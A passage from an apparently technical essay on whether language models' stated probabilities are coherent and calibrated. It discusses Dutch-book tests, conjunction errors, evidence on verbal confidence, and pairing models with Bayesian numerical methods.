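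Some models do much better on this test. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 about state results in the 2020 US presidential election. The probabilities it gave for a claim and for the claim's negation summed almost exactly to 1. But it sometimes rated two results together as more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. The researchers had told GPT-5 to answer as people of various ages and backgrounds, which may have affected its answers.

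If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this rule with two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. They argued that a model should be at least as confident when given the author's name as when it has to work out the name itself. Confidence measured by agreement among 16 runs fell on 31% of questions when the name was given. Stated confidence fell on only 4.9%, mainly because the model said it was almost certain of everything.

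The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. With 16 runs, an agreement of 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so some of the falls could be due to chance. Other falls could be reasonable. For example, a model may give a high probability that Smith wrote a book and be able to state where Smith was born. If someone then tells it that the author was Jones, whose birthplace it can't state, its confidence in its answer about the author's birthplace should fall.

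### Betting against a language model

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns on the next day. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if not. The bettor buys $b_i$ shares in each event at price $p_i$ (a negative number means a sale), trading at most one share in total. The largest guaranteed profit is

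$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This number is also the smallest $\delta$ for which we could make the whole set coherent by changing each probability by at most $\delta$.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should sum to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bettor can buy a third of a share in each of the first two events and sell a third of a share in the third. The payouts cancel in every outcome, leaving a profit of $0.0334/3 \approx 0.011$ dollars.

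The average profit ranged from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore nearly coherent, while Mistral's probabilities were typically about 20 percentage points away from any coherent set. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding irrelevant remarks to the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold. One remark that increased it was that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

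When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. The model could evidently make its probabilities consistent with each other when it saw the related questions together. In mathematics, this remedy works only for a limited set of claims, because there are infinitely many related statements and no program can be coherent over all of arithmetic. None of these coherence tests used mathematical claims.

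Coherence alone does not make probabilities useful. A model that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third, regardless of the text, would pass every check that Li and colleagues used. But incoherence can be a sign of inaccurate probabilities. In the stock-return test, ranking the 15 models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Measuring calibration would not be enough to detect incoherence, since Matta and colleagues found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the axioms unchanged.

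### Is the number only an imitation of human talk?

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated confidences in multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggested that they "might be imitating human expressions". Newer models can show a similar pattern. In the test by Li and colleagues, 70% of Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05.

Evidence from inside the networks also supports this objection. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a small group of components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is right. In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. These had 85% coverage for a target of 90%, compared with 63% for the intervals the model wrote.

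The usual reply is that a number that predicts errors is informative, whatever its origin. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence, for example, had an AUROC of 0.94 on competition problems. Imitation could even help stated confidence predict errors, because people express more doubt about hard questions, and models make more mistakes on them. There is also evidence that stated confidence is more than imitation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers found that the signal a network computes while answering explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. The same paper reports that small models state nearly maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, so the objection is largely right for them.

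A version of the same objection applies to numerical error bars. Nobody believes that $e^x$ is a Brownian path, and people often choose a Brownian prior because it makes the calculation easy. We should therefore judge both kinds of number by how well they predict errors, not by whether they represent a belief.

Where a probability comes from still matters for new problems. We can trace a numerical error bar back to its prior and work out for which functions it would be wrong. For a language model's confidence, we have little evidence except its record on similar questions. The reply is therefore convincing for competition mathematics, where that record is long, but much weaker for open conjectures.

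### Combining the two

Lei and Cooper used language models in Bayesian optimisation in place of the Gaussian process that normally predicts a function's values at untried points. A standard rule then used the models' predictions and token probabilities to choose the next point. They tried this on a mathematical test function, tuning a machine-learning program and designing a battery. The wording of the prompt, and whether it asked about points together or separately, changed which points the search tried and how close it came to the best value.

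Alternatively, the language model could suggest the prior and leave the calculation to a numerical method. The posterior would then obey the axioms, and the prior would be on record. This could help with both earlier examples, because a language model can infer properties of a function from its formula that a solver cannot infer from the computed values alone. Given $e^x$, the model can recognise a smooth function and suggest the integrated Brownian prior, which gave a much better error bar. Given $\sin^2(4\pi x)$, it can work out that the function repeats every 0.25 and avoid placing the points that far apart.

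The evidence on intervals is a reason for caution, because a model that is too sure of its estimates may also suggest priors that are too narrow. The models that Venkatesh and colleagues tested also did not predict well how algorithms would perform, which would help us choose between algorithms. But for many integrals, we can use a slower, more accurate calculation to produce as many labelled examples as we need. We could then use conformal prediction to correct the combined method's error bars, as long as the new integrals resemble the labelled ones.
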